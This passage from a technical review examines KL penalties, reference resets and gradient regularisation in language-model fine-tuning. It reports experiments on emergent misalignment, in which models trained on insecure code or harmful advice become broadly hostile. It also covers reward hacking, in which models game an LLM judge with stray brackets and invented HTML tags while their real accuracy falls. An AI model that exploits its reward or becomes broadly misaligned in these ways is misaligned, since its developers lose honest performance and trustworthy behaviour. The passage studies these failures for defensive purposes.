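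This suggests penalising internal changes directly, but the only such test among recent defences against harmful fine-tuning was inconclusive. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty on changes in a model's activations on its training data. At every strength tested, the model learned both the training task and the unwanted behaviour almost exactly as it did without the penalty, so the penalty was probably too weak to have any effect.

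### Emergent misalignment

The same team tested a KL penalty against emergent misalignment, a more dangerous change outside the training task. Betley and colleagues gave it that name in 2025, when they found that a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws could also become hostile or harmful on unrelated questions.

Kaczér and colleagues used supervised training to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples, about 340 updates. The penalty compared the model with its original version on the harmful training examples, not on the unrelated test questions. Another model graded the answers, and only coherent answers with a very low alignment score counted as misaligned.

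They also tried mixing in ordinary chat prompts with answers written by the original model. Training on these answers is equivalent to minimising KL(π0‖π) on those prompts, so this method works much like a penalty on unrelated prompts. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Training | Misaligned answers, unrelated questions | Misaligned answers, training topic |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1% | 1.3% |
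| Harmful examples only | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 5% extra data, original model's answers | 2.4% | 37.2% |
| 50% extra data, original model's answers | 0.5% | 37.0% |

The penalty affected prompts on which it never compared the models. At 0.03 it cut misalignment by 43 per cent on unrelated questions but by only 4 per cent on the training topic. The two-prompt example shows how this could happen. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.1 reduces the probability of the harmful response from 21 to 0.015 per cent, while the rewarded response remains almost certain. Behaviour that starts out rare and becomes more common only as a side effect needs a large change in the weights, so limiting that change suppresses it first.

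But a penalty strong enough to nearly eliminate the side effect also blocked much of what the model was supposed to learn. Training on the original model's answers to other prompts as well avoided this problem. As with InstructGPT, extra data from outside the task protected other behaviour more selectively than a stronger penalty within it. The extra data left more incoherent answers, though. On unrelated questions, about 13 per cent of answers were incoherent at the 50 per cent setting, compared with about 1 per cent for the penalty at 0.1.

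The training task in this experiment was giving harmful advice, so few developers would object to a penalty that kept the model from learning it. But the same penalty also interfered with harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems in which the symbols for addition, multiplication and other operations had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy on the three versions of this task, but with the penalty at 0.1, accuracy never exceeded 1 per cent. On questions in Faroese, the penalty slightly improved accuracy, from 41.6 to 44.6 per cent. The penalty appears to interfere most when the correct answer contradicts something the model already does confidently.

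The larger Qwen2.5-32B showed a similar pattern. On medical advice, for example, a coefficient of 0.1 reduced misaligned answers from 35.4 to 2.5 per cent on unrelated questions and from 64.3 to 37.7 per cent on the training topic. Each of these results comes from a single run. The team also applied the penalty in reinforcement learning on school mathematics, but measured only how well the model learned, not whether the penalty prevents emergent misalignment. Accuracy was 66 per cent before training. After training, it was 91 per cent without a penalty, 88 per cent with a coefficient of 0.1 and 61 per cent with a coefficient of 1.

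Emergent misalignment is also less common than the first experiments suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. They tested checkpoints during fine-tuning and found that it appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the main task. In medical fine-tuning, stopping early avoided one form of it, a spread of untruthful answers, in 67 per cent of cases.

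This timing fits the two-prompt example, where the rewarded response is almost certain long before the harmful one becomes common. It also means that early stopping can partly replace the penalty, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with learned rewards. A developer can use either method without knowing which unrelated behaviour is at risk, but still has to choose a stopping point or a penalty coefficient, and performance on the training task alone gives little guidance.

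### When the penalty is removed

If the penalty leads a model to a stable narrow solution, the model should stay there after the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence against this from *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026). A KL penalty suppressed the broad misalignment, but minimal further training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread beyond the training task.

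Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment on one topic only, and is a more stable solution. Ordinary training therefore favours the general solution, and the penalty has to keep counteracting this. Once the penalty is removed, further training moves the model towards general misalignment.

Here the penalty delayed the departure, because the training that followed had no penalty. The result doesn't show that the model would have departed with the penalty in place. On the bounded-tilt reading, the model should also move once the penalty is removed, because removing it changes the optimum. Testing whether the model departs under a constant penalty would take a long run with regular checks on unrelated prompts, and Kaczér and colleagues' runs were too short for that.

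The result matters most when several rounds of training follow one another. A company that fine-tunes a model with a penalty and releases its weights cannot control whether the next developer uses one. Some methods also weaken the penalty on purpose. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a KL penalty that decays during fine-tuning as a way to stop a model from picking up another model's hidden traits through apparently unrelated data. If those traits return as easily as broad misalignment did, the weakly penalised steps at the end could undo the earlier protection.

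## Long training runs that reset or drop the reference

In some long training runs, developers keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained. In others, they omit the penalty. Neither kind of run has the single fixed end point that the bounded-tilt reading relies on.

### How the limit grows with each reset

Suppose a first round of training reaches its optimum, π0·exp(r/β)/Z. A reset makes this policy the new reference, so a second round multiplies each response's weight by exp(r/β) again. After n such rounds the policy is

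π0(y) · exp(n·r(y)/β) / Z

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this result and point out that a single run against the original reference, with a coefficient of β/n, has the same optimum. If all rewards lie between a and b, log(π/π0) can therefore be at most n·(b − a)/β from zero, and this limit rises by (b − a)/β with every round.

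If one behaviour earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, three rounds at β = 0.1 multiply the odds of that behaviour by exp(30), or about 11 trillion. The table applies this to the trick that the original model produces once in a billion responses.

| Rounds at β = 0.1 | Single run with the same optimum | Probability of the trick | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
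|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β = 0.1 | 0.002% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | β = 0.05 | 33% | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 3 | β = 0.033 | 99.99% | 1.1 | 20.7 |

After one round the penalty seems to have worked, but after three the model does almost nothing but the trick. A developer who tracks only the KL from the latest reference never sees more than 2.9 nats. Even the sum over the three rounds is only 4.0 nats, while the policy is 20.7 nats from where it started.

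If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the policy ends each round at the same KL divergence from that round's reference, σ²/(2β²), but its divergence from the original model grows with the square of the number of rounds. With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the policy ends each round 2 nats from that round's reference, and after ten rounds it is 200 nats from the original model.

Responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions even when the reference is reset. With a perfect 0/1 checker and a model that often succeeds honestly, extra rounds therefore only bring the policy closer to the original model conditioned on success. Resets matter more when the reward slightly favours a wrong response, because each round multiplies the odds of that response again.

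### Rounds that end early

Real rounds may end well before they converge. In the idealised run, a reset then brings the penalty back to zero, and the policy returns to full speed. If each round lasts for training time T, the policy after n rounds is proportional to π0·exp(s·r), with

s = n · (1 − exp(−βT))/β

The total drift grows in proportion to the number of rounds and has no limit. When βT is 3, where T is the length of each round, the policy moves on average at 32 per cent of the speed of a run without a penalty. When βT is 1 it moves at 63 per cent, and when βT is 0.1 at 95 per cent. A penalty with regular resets therefore only slows the drift, by an amount that depends on β and T.

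Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, measured how much of the theoretical tilt each round of training achieves. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next step in a plan, either one of 8 safety tests or one of 12 stages in solving a physics problem. Each choice had a fixed reward that the prompt didn't show. They trained for eight rounds of four updates each at β = 0.375, resetting the reference to the latest policy at the start of each round. They sampled 4,096 responses from every position in the plan to estimate the model's probabilities.

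If every round had converged, the eight rounds would have matched a single optimum at β = 0.047. The measured changes instead fitted a coefficient about 3.0 times as large for the safety tests and 3.5 times as large for the physics problem, so each round had produced roughly a third of the tilt it would have produced at convergence. A single factor for each task fitted all eight rounds, as the equation above predicts for rounds of equal length.

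The factor came close to 1 when β was at least 1.5, or when Song and Zhu gave each round eight times as much training. If we choose T in the idealised run to match the factor of 3.0, the equation predicts 1.25 for β = 1.5 and 1.04 for the longer rounds, which fits both changes fairly well. The tasks were very simple, though, with at most seven options at a time and responses of no more than 32 tokens. Song and Zhu also estimated the factor from the same runs it describes. With the factor included, the formula's predictions for individual choices correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 in the first task and 0.89 in the second.

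### NVIDIA's prolonged training

*Scaling Up RL*, published in July 2025, describes much longer training. A team at NVIDIA started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight consecutive runs, with a penalty coefficient of only 0.0001.

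The team writes that the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss as training went on, and that the policy's updates became smaller. To counter this, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reinitialised the optimizer, which sizes each update using running averages of past gradients. They did this when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, and they describe sudden jumps in KL as another warning sign.

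The first reset gives the clearest comparison because later stages also changed other things. When the team extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. They then reset the reference and the optimizer, kept the other settings the same, and validation scores continued to improve. The team added instruction-following data for the third run, penalised responses that failed to end properly in the fourth and fifth, doubled the number of responses per prompt in the sixth and seventh, and allowed longer responses in the eighth.

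By the end, the model's average score had risen by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. These gains came from the whole recipe. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. The team also used validation scores that included parts of the final benchmarks to decide when to intervene, which may have inflated the results somewhat.

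It is surprising that a KL coefficient of 0.0001 could hold the model back at all. For a reward between 0 and 1, it allows log(π/π0) to reach 10,000 in a single round, so the team can't have needed resets to get past the theoretical limit. In the idealised run, the penalty would cancel only 0.1 per cent of the reward's push after the log-odds of success had risen by 10.

One possible explanation is that a small KL term can dominate the loss but have little influence on the update. GRPO subtracts each group's average reward, so the reward part of the loss is usually close to zero even when its gradient is large.

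The way the team estimated the KL term could also have affected training. They put w − 1 − log w in the loss, where w is π0/π. If the policy samples a token to which the reference assigns 10,000 times as much probability, the gradient for that token has a factor of about 10,000. Multiplying by β reduces this to about 1, which is as large as the contribution from a typical reward. A few such tokens could make KL jump and disturb training even though the average penalty is negligible.

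The comparison can't separate the effects of the new reference and the new optimizer state, since the team always changed both. They did find the small penalty useful in itself. Without it, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed early in training, and adding it reduced the collapse.

### Resets against a weaker penalty

If the only problem were an overly large KL term, reducing β should work as well as resetting the reference. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They trained with a variant of GRPO and reset the reference at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps, instead of waiting for progress to stop. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to the dataset's own summary.

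| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference greatly improved three of the four models and made no real difference for the strongest. For the Pythia models, Ackermann and colleagues tried KL coefficients (β) from 0.03 to 0.1 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. The higher range makes sense if the effects of successive rounds add up, since five rounds at β = 0.3 have the same optimum as one run at β = 0.06.

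They compared these two settings on Pythia 1B. After 1,200 steps, the run with resets and the run with a fixed β of 0.06 had similar scores from the reward model used in training, as the formula predicts, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets. At the same KL from the original model, none of the fixed β values they tried matched the gold scores achieved with resets.

Unfinished rounds don't explain this result on their own. In the idealised run, n rounds of length T at β end at the same policy as one run of length nT at β/n, whether or not the rounds converge. The single run's penalty is n times weaker than each round's, but the run is n times longer, and these differences cancel. The advantage of resets must therefore come from something the idealised run leaves out.

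Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty in stages, to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third and so on. If each round converges, this schedule and resets reach the same optimum at the end of every round. On Pythia 1B the schedule did notably better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

### What a reset preserves from an unfinished round

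If every round had converged to the optimum in the formula, the schedule and the resets would have produced the same policies and scores. Their results differed, so the outcome depended on the path training took. A reset changes that path by replacing the reference with whatever policy the last round reached.

Suppose that, through chance in sampling, a round leaves one of several correct solutions with a tenth of the share it would have at the optimum. Under the schedule, the penalty still compares the policy with the original model, so it pulls the solution back up whenever the policy samples it. After a reset, the smaller share is part of the reference, so the penalty resists a recovery. The same applies to anything good that a round found by accident. A longer run can undo these chance changes if the reference is fixed, but a reset makes them part of the next target.

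For a run that doesn't converge, the number of rounds and β are not enough to calculate where the policy will be. They give its position on the idealised path, but the actual policy also reflects chance deviations from every earlier round. In *ARMOR*, replacing the reference from time to time also improved results, so these deviations are evidently not always harmful.

Some of the difference between the two methods may arise because resets move the policy faster along the same path. In the idealised run with βT = 1, five rounds with resets achieve 63 per cent of the full tilt, but the schedule achieves only 54 per cent because its penalty still applies to the policy's whole distance from the original model. This difference in speed can't explain why resets also gave a better gold score than a fixed β at similar training scores.

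The theory might also not match because Ackermann and colleagues put the KL estimate in the loss, where it may have the wrong gradient, such as that of KL(π0‖π). Rounds with that penalty don't combine into a single run at β/n, so the schedule and the resets could have had different optima even if training had converged perfectly.

Ackermann and colleagues' explanation concerns how sharply the reward changes around the policy. They followed Pythia 1B through several resets. After each reset, the gradient became large and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, small random changes to the weights reduced the reward less, and the reward model's scores for the policy's responses matched the gold model's more closely. The next round then began where the reward model was more accurate, and the new reference, which the schedule lacks, kept the policy nearby.

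On this account, a team should continue each round for some time after the reward stops rising. When Ackermann and colleagues varied the length of the rounds in runs of 1,500 steps, longer rounds gave higher gold scores at the same KL, though they need much more computation for the same number of resets. Comparing resets with the schedule at several round lengths would be a useful further test. If unfinished rounds cause the difference between them, it should shrink as the rounds get longer.

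Their mathematical argument is only suggestive for language models. It assumes that responses are points in a continuous space, that the policy is a bell curve around one of them, and that true quality changes smoothly with distance. They acknowledge that distance between texts is hard to define and that a correct answer to a math problem can be very close to a wrong one.

### Replacing the penalty with gradient regularisation

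If resets help by leading training to places where the gradient is small, a developer could aim for a small gradient directly. Ackermann and colleagues do this by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared size from the objective. They estimate how this size changes by computing the gradient again at slightly altered weights. The method has no reference policy, so nothing in it limits the distance from the original model.

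They compared it with the other methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the one in the dataset. All runs used early stopping.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
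| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Here resets beat the fixed reference only for the smallest model, by half a percentage point. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5B model with three different starting models and reward models, the average win rates were 30.4 per cent with a fixed reference, 30.6 per cent with resets and 32.6 per cent with gradient regularisation. The large advantage of resets on Reddit summaries therefore doesn't seem to be general. Early stopping may partly explain this, because it ends a run before a fixed penalty or an inaccurate reward can do much damage.

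The most dramatic results come from an easily exploited reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some runs used an automatic check of the answer. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy after training.

| Method | 0.5B, automatic check | 1.5B, automatic check | 0.5B, model as judge | 1.5B, model as judge |
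|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the larger model almost stopped solving problems when its reward was the judge's score. Unregularised models learned to raise that score by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, while their accuracy fell. A KL penalty of 0.05 prevented this collapse in the larger model. When the reward came from the automatic check, the same penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 percentage points and had almost no effect on the larger model's.

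How much a fixed reference helped therefore depended on how easily the model could exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues didn't test resets in this experiment. If fooling the judge earns more reward than solving the problem, the formula implies that each reset would weaken the protection, because the new reference would include any undetected cheating the model had already learned, and the penalty would no longer discourage that much cheating.

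If a reward model is wrong in the same way over a broad range of responses, the gradient there may be small, and gradient regularisation could favour those responses. The method's developers point out this weakness but didn't see it happen in their experiments.

### Recipes without a penalty

Much recent work on reasoning models has dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes the training system that *ARMOR* later used for its first stage. The paper argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly from the initial model, so the restriction "is not necessary". DAPO bases rewards on checking the final answer, which the team considers less open to exploitation than using a reward model.

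This reason shows that useful training can take a model far from its base, but not that the distance is harmless. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B and raised its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from almost zero to 50 per cent. Ordinary GRPO reached 30 per cent, and the team broke down the remaining improvement by adding their techniques one at a time. The largest gain, 8 percentage points, came from discarding prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong. No step isolated the removal of the KL term, so the breakdown can't show what it contributed.

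*DAPO* still clips the probability ratio in each update, but the clip doesn't limit the total distance the policy moves. *DAPO* also discards uninformative prompts and refills each batch with prompts on which the model still has mixed results. This may help the policy keep moving, because the gradient from the reward doesn't weaken as much as in ordinary GRPO. The NVIDIA team used the same prompt filtering together with its small KL penalty.

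That team offers a reason developers disagree. A base model that hasn't been trained on examples of reasoning has to change a lot before it reasons well, so a penalty holds it back. The NVIDIA team's model could already reason coherently, and a penalty helped preserve that ability. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by training both kinds of model with and without the penalty.

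Ackermann and colleagues list two other large models trained without the penalty, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3. Moonshot AI kept the penalty in Kimi K2 for stability. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists Open-Reasoner-Zero as another recipe without a penalty. The paper analyses training in which the reference becomes the current policy at every outer iteration. Even its guarantee for an algorithm with PPO-style clipping relies on a KL penalty towards the current policy, so the theory doesn't cover recipes that use clipping alone.

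Dropping all regularisation can reduce accuracy on some problems, even when answers are checked automatically. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics for 1,000 steps and grouped the problems by how well the model did on them originally. Without regularisation, accuracy improved in every group during the first 250 steps. After that, it rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent on the easiest problems but fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent on the hardest. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest problems continued to improve, to 16.2 per cent. The differences are small, and the experiment had no run with a KL penalty.

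### Recipes with a moving reference

Some developers want the policy to move away from the base model and use the penalty only to control how fast it moves. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) rewarded correct answers less when the reasoning before them was longer. They worried that the model would learn to stop early and forget how to reason if it changed too quickly, so they replaced the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. They compare the penalty to a trust region, which limits how far a policy may move before the algorithm takes new measurements.

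Ayoub and colleagues' models learned to be brief without losing accuracy. On GSM8K, responses from Qwen2.5 7B were 22 per cent shorter than after ordinary training, with the same accuracy of 91 per cent. The researchers chose the β and the interval between resets that gave the highest accuracy on these problems in ordinary training, then used the same values with the new reward. They did not choose them to keep the model within any particular distance of the original.

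Most published coefficients come from choices of this kind, and they are hard to compare. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the rewards for correctness and formatting could add up to 5, so their β of 0.05 corresponds to 0.01 for a reward between 0 and 1. NVIDIA used 0.0001, and Huang, Wu and colleagues report 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1. How the code estimates the penalty or averages it over tokens can matter even more than these differences in scale.

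A training report usually describes one successful recipe, in which the developers changed many things to improve the model. Without a second run that differs only in the reference or in β, a reader can't tell whether the penalty mattered. The reports may also leave out failed runs, so a reader can't infer from several successes how often training without a penalty fails.

The distance from the latest reference is a poor measure of the distance from the original model, as the example with the trick shows, and a developer who has dropped the penalty doesn't need to calculate either distance. To find out whether a long run keeps drifting, a team would have to keep a copy of the original model, measure the policy's KL from it in every round, and test for behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.
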